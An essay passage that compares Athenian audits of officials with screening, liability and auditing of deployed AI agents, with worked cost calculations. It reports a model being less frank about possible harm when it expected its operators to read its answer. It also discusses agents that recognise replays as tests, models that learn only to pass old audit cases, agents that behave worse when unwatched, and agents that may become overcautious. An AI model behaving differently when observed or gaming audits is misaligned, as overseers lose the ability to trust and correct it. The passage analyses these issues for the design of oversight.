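The example treats each agent as a separate individual, as Athenian officials were. But if a company runs 100 copies of one model, either all of them are fit or none are. Suppose each unfit agent causes the $5 million loss in its first month. With 100 separate agents, about two unfit ones would pass the screen and cause $10 million of losses. With 100 copies, there is a 98% chance of no loss and a 2% chance of losing $500 million. The average loss is $10 million in both cases, but a company with $50 million could almost certainly pay for the separate failures and could not pay for the shared one, so copying makes Shavell's second condition harder to meet.

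Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agreement between several agents may also be poor evidence if they share a model. For AI systems that do scientific research, he recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. The ten members of an Athenian board could also all be wrong together, but they at least came from different tribes and had different histories.

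Because all 100 copies are of the same model, the company can put one to work for a month and hold back the other 99. If the model is unfit, the company loses $5 million instead of $500 million. On average, this trial costs $250,000 in losses and about $1.6 million in delayed work, far less than the $11.9 million expected cost of relying on the screen for all 100 copies. Utah's first 100 acne patients serve a similar purpose. The trial works only if the fault appears early, and a rare fault may not, as the sampling figures for Utah showed.

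An auditor can also run an agent again on the same case, as Anthropic did after the break-ins. A failure in one replay out of 100 may be due to chance, but if the agent fails in 90, the fault is probably in the model or its instructions. Replays should therefore make later checks on AI agents fairer than most Athenian trials, if the auditor can recreate the original conditions and the agent does not recognise the replay as a test.

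### New versions in the same post

An update can in effect put a new official in the same post. A company that installs a new version every three months, each with a 5% chance of being unfit, takes the original risk four times a year. If an unfit version does $100,000 of harm a month, the expected cost of relying on the monthly check alone rises from $10,000 to $35,000.

Screening becomes more attractive at the same time, because a company that rejects an update can keep using the old version. If the old version is fit and each update would add $5,000 of value before the next update arrives, wrongly rejecting 10% of the fit updates costs $1,900 a year. Screening every update and keeping the monthly check would cost about $16,000 in all, less than half the cost of the monthly check alone. The screen is therefore well worth using on updates, even though it was wasteful for a new agent with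 no substitute.

### Who bears the penalty

The restrictions on an Athenian official awaiting his audit gave the city what Jennifer Roberts calls a lien on his property and civic freedom (quoted in Lane 2023, *Plato and the Idea of Political Office*). An AI agent has no property to seize or citizenship to lose. Switching it off protects people from further harm but doesn't compensate those it has already harmed.

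*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) suggests who should be penalised when a wrongdoer cannot pay. People and companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they may do have too little reason to be careful, because they will never have to pay for harm beyond what they own. One remedy is to make someone with some control over them liable instead. For an AI agent, that means the developer, the deployer or both. The deployer decides which accounts the agent can use and can switch it off, while the developer trains the model. Each should pay for the faults it could most easily have prevented.

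Moving the penalty to a company works only if the company can pay. In the earlier example, the screen costs $19,000 per agent because it wrongly rejects some agents, and it prevents a $5 million loss 3% of the time, which saves society $150,000 per agent on average. But a small deployer with one agent and $500,000 in assets can lose no more than $500,000, so the screen saves it only $15,000 on average, and it would rationally skip the screen. The screen would save the deployer more than it costs only if the deployer's assets exceeded about $633,000.

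A government could require such a deployer to hold more assets or to pass the screen before using the agent. Insurance could also cover the loss, but it helps prevent harm only if the insurer can see how careful the deployer is and sets the premium accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured deployer has little reason to spend money on safety.

The type of liability affects how many agents a company runs. Under negligence, a company that takes enough care pays nothing for the harm that remains. Shavell points out that it then has too little reason to limit how much it does. If a well-tested agent earns its owner $1,000 a month but still causes $1,500 of expected harm to other people, the owner would run as many copies as it could find work for. Under strict liability, the owner would have to pay for all the harm, so it would run none. This is a strong argument for applying strict liability to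 widely copied agents, especially as a court would not have to decide how much testing was enough. However, companies would also have to pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented, which could keep some useful agents off the market.

A fine on a company may also leave the people who made the decision unpunished. Lane stresses that every Athenian official had to pass his audit individually, not as part of a group. She imagines applying the same rule to the councillors and ministers responsible for building safety before the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. A yearly audit could, for example, have exposed a minister's failure to answer a letter from a parliamentary group. The idea is attractive, but the Athenians did not always follow it, if Antiphon's story of the ten treasurers is true. Personal penalties would also give managers the same reason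 Nicias had for letting a failure continue.

### Does an AI agent behave better if it expects an audit?

A treasurer who expected an audit had a reason not to steal. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) argues that software could respond similarly. A rational agent that may face a penalty for failing at a task would prioritize the task and devote more resources to it. It could also keep the information it would need to explain itself, and point out circumstances beyond its control. The paper discusses how to design such agents and does not test existing ones.

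There is some evidence that AI models respond to who may be watching. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 was less frank about possible harm when it expected its operators to read the answer. Expecting a reader can therefore change what a model writes, though not necessarily for the better. The replays do not show that expecting an audit would change what a model does.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the threat of a later penalty would deter an AI agent. The threat works only if the agent aims to avoid the penalty, and a language model has that aim only if its training or instructions produce it. The copy that does the work may have finished long before the audit, so any penalty would fall on other copies or a later version. Törnberg notes that agents can change identity, which weakens any concern for reputation, and that researchers still understand little about how agents respond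 to incentives. He concludes that identifiable people or organisations must answer for the agents.

An agent that did respond to the prospect of being called to account might become too cautious. Cranefield and Oren cite research suggesting that people who expect to be called to account are more wary of change and take fewer risks. They think a rational software agent would avoid this problem unless its designers had built human biases into it. But language models learn from human writing, so they may well pick up such biases without anyone intending it.

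An audit can improve conduct even if the agent ignores it. Kun describes the purpose of accountability as better behaviour in future, and for AI the judgement should lead the responsible company to update the system. An Athenian court could frighten the next treasurer but not change his character, whereas a developer can retrain a model on the cases it got wrong. The next audit then needs new cases, because the model may have learned only to pass the old ones.

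A deployer could test whether the threat of an audit deters misconduct by giving an agent the same tasks in two randomly chosen groups of runs. In one group, it would tell the agent that an auditor will read the full record and may have the agent withdrawn. In the other, it would say that nobody will read the record. If the warning cut misconduct from 10% of runs to 5%, the deployer would need about 430 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference that large would be a reason to announce audits, but also to check some work without warning, because the agent would have behaved worse when it thought nobody would look.
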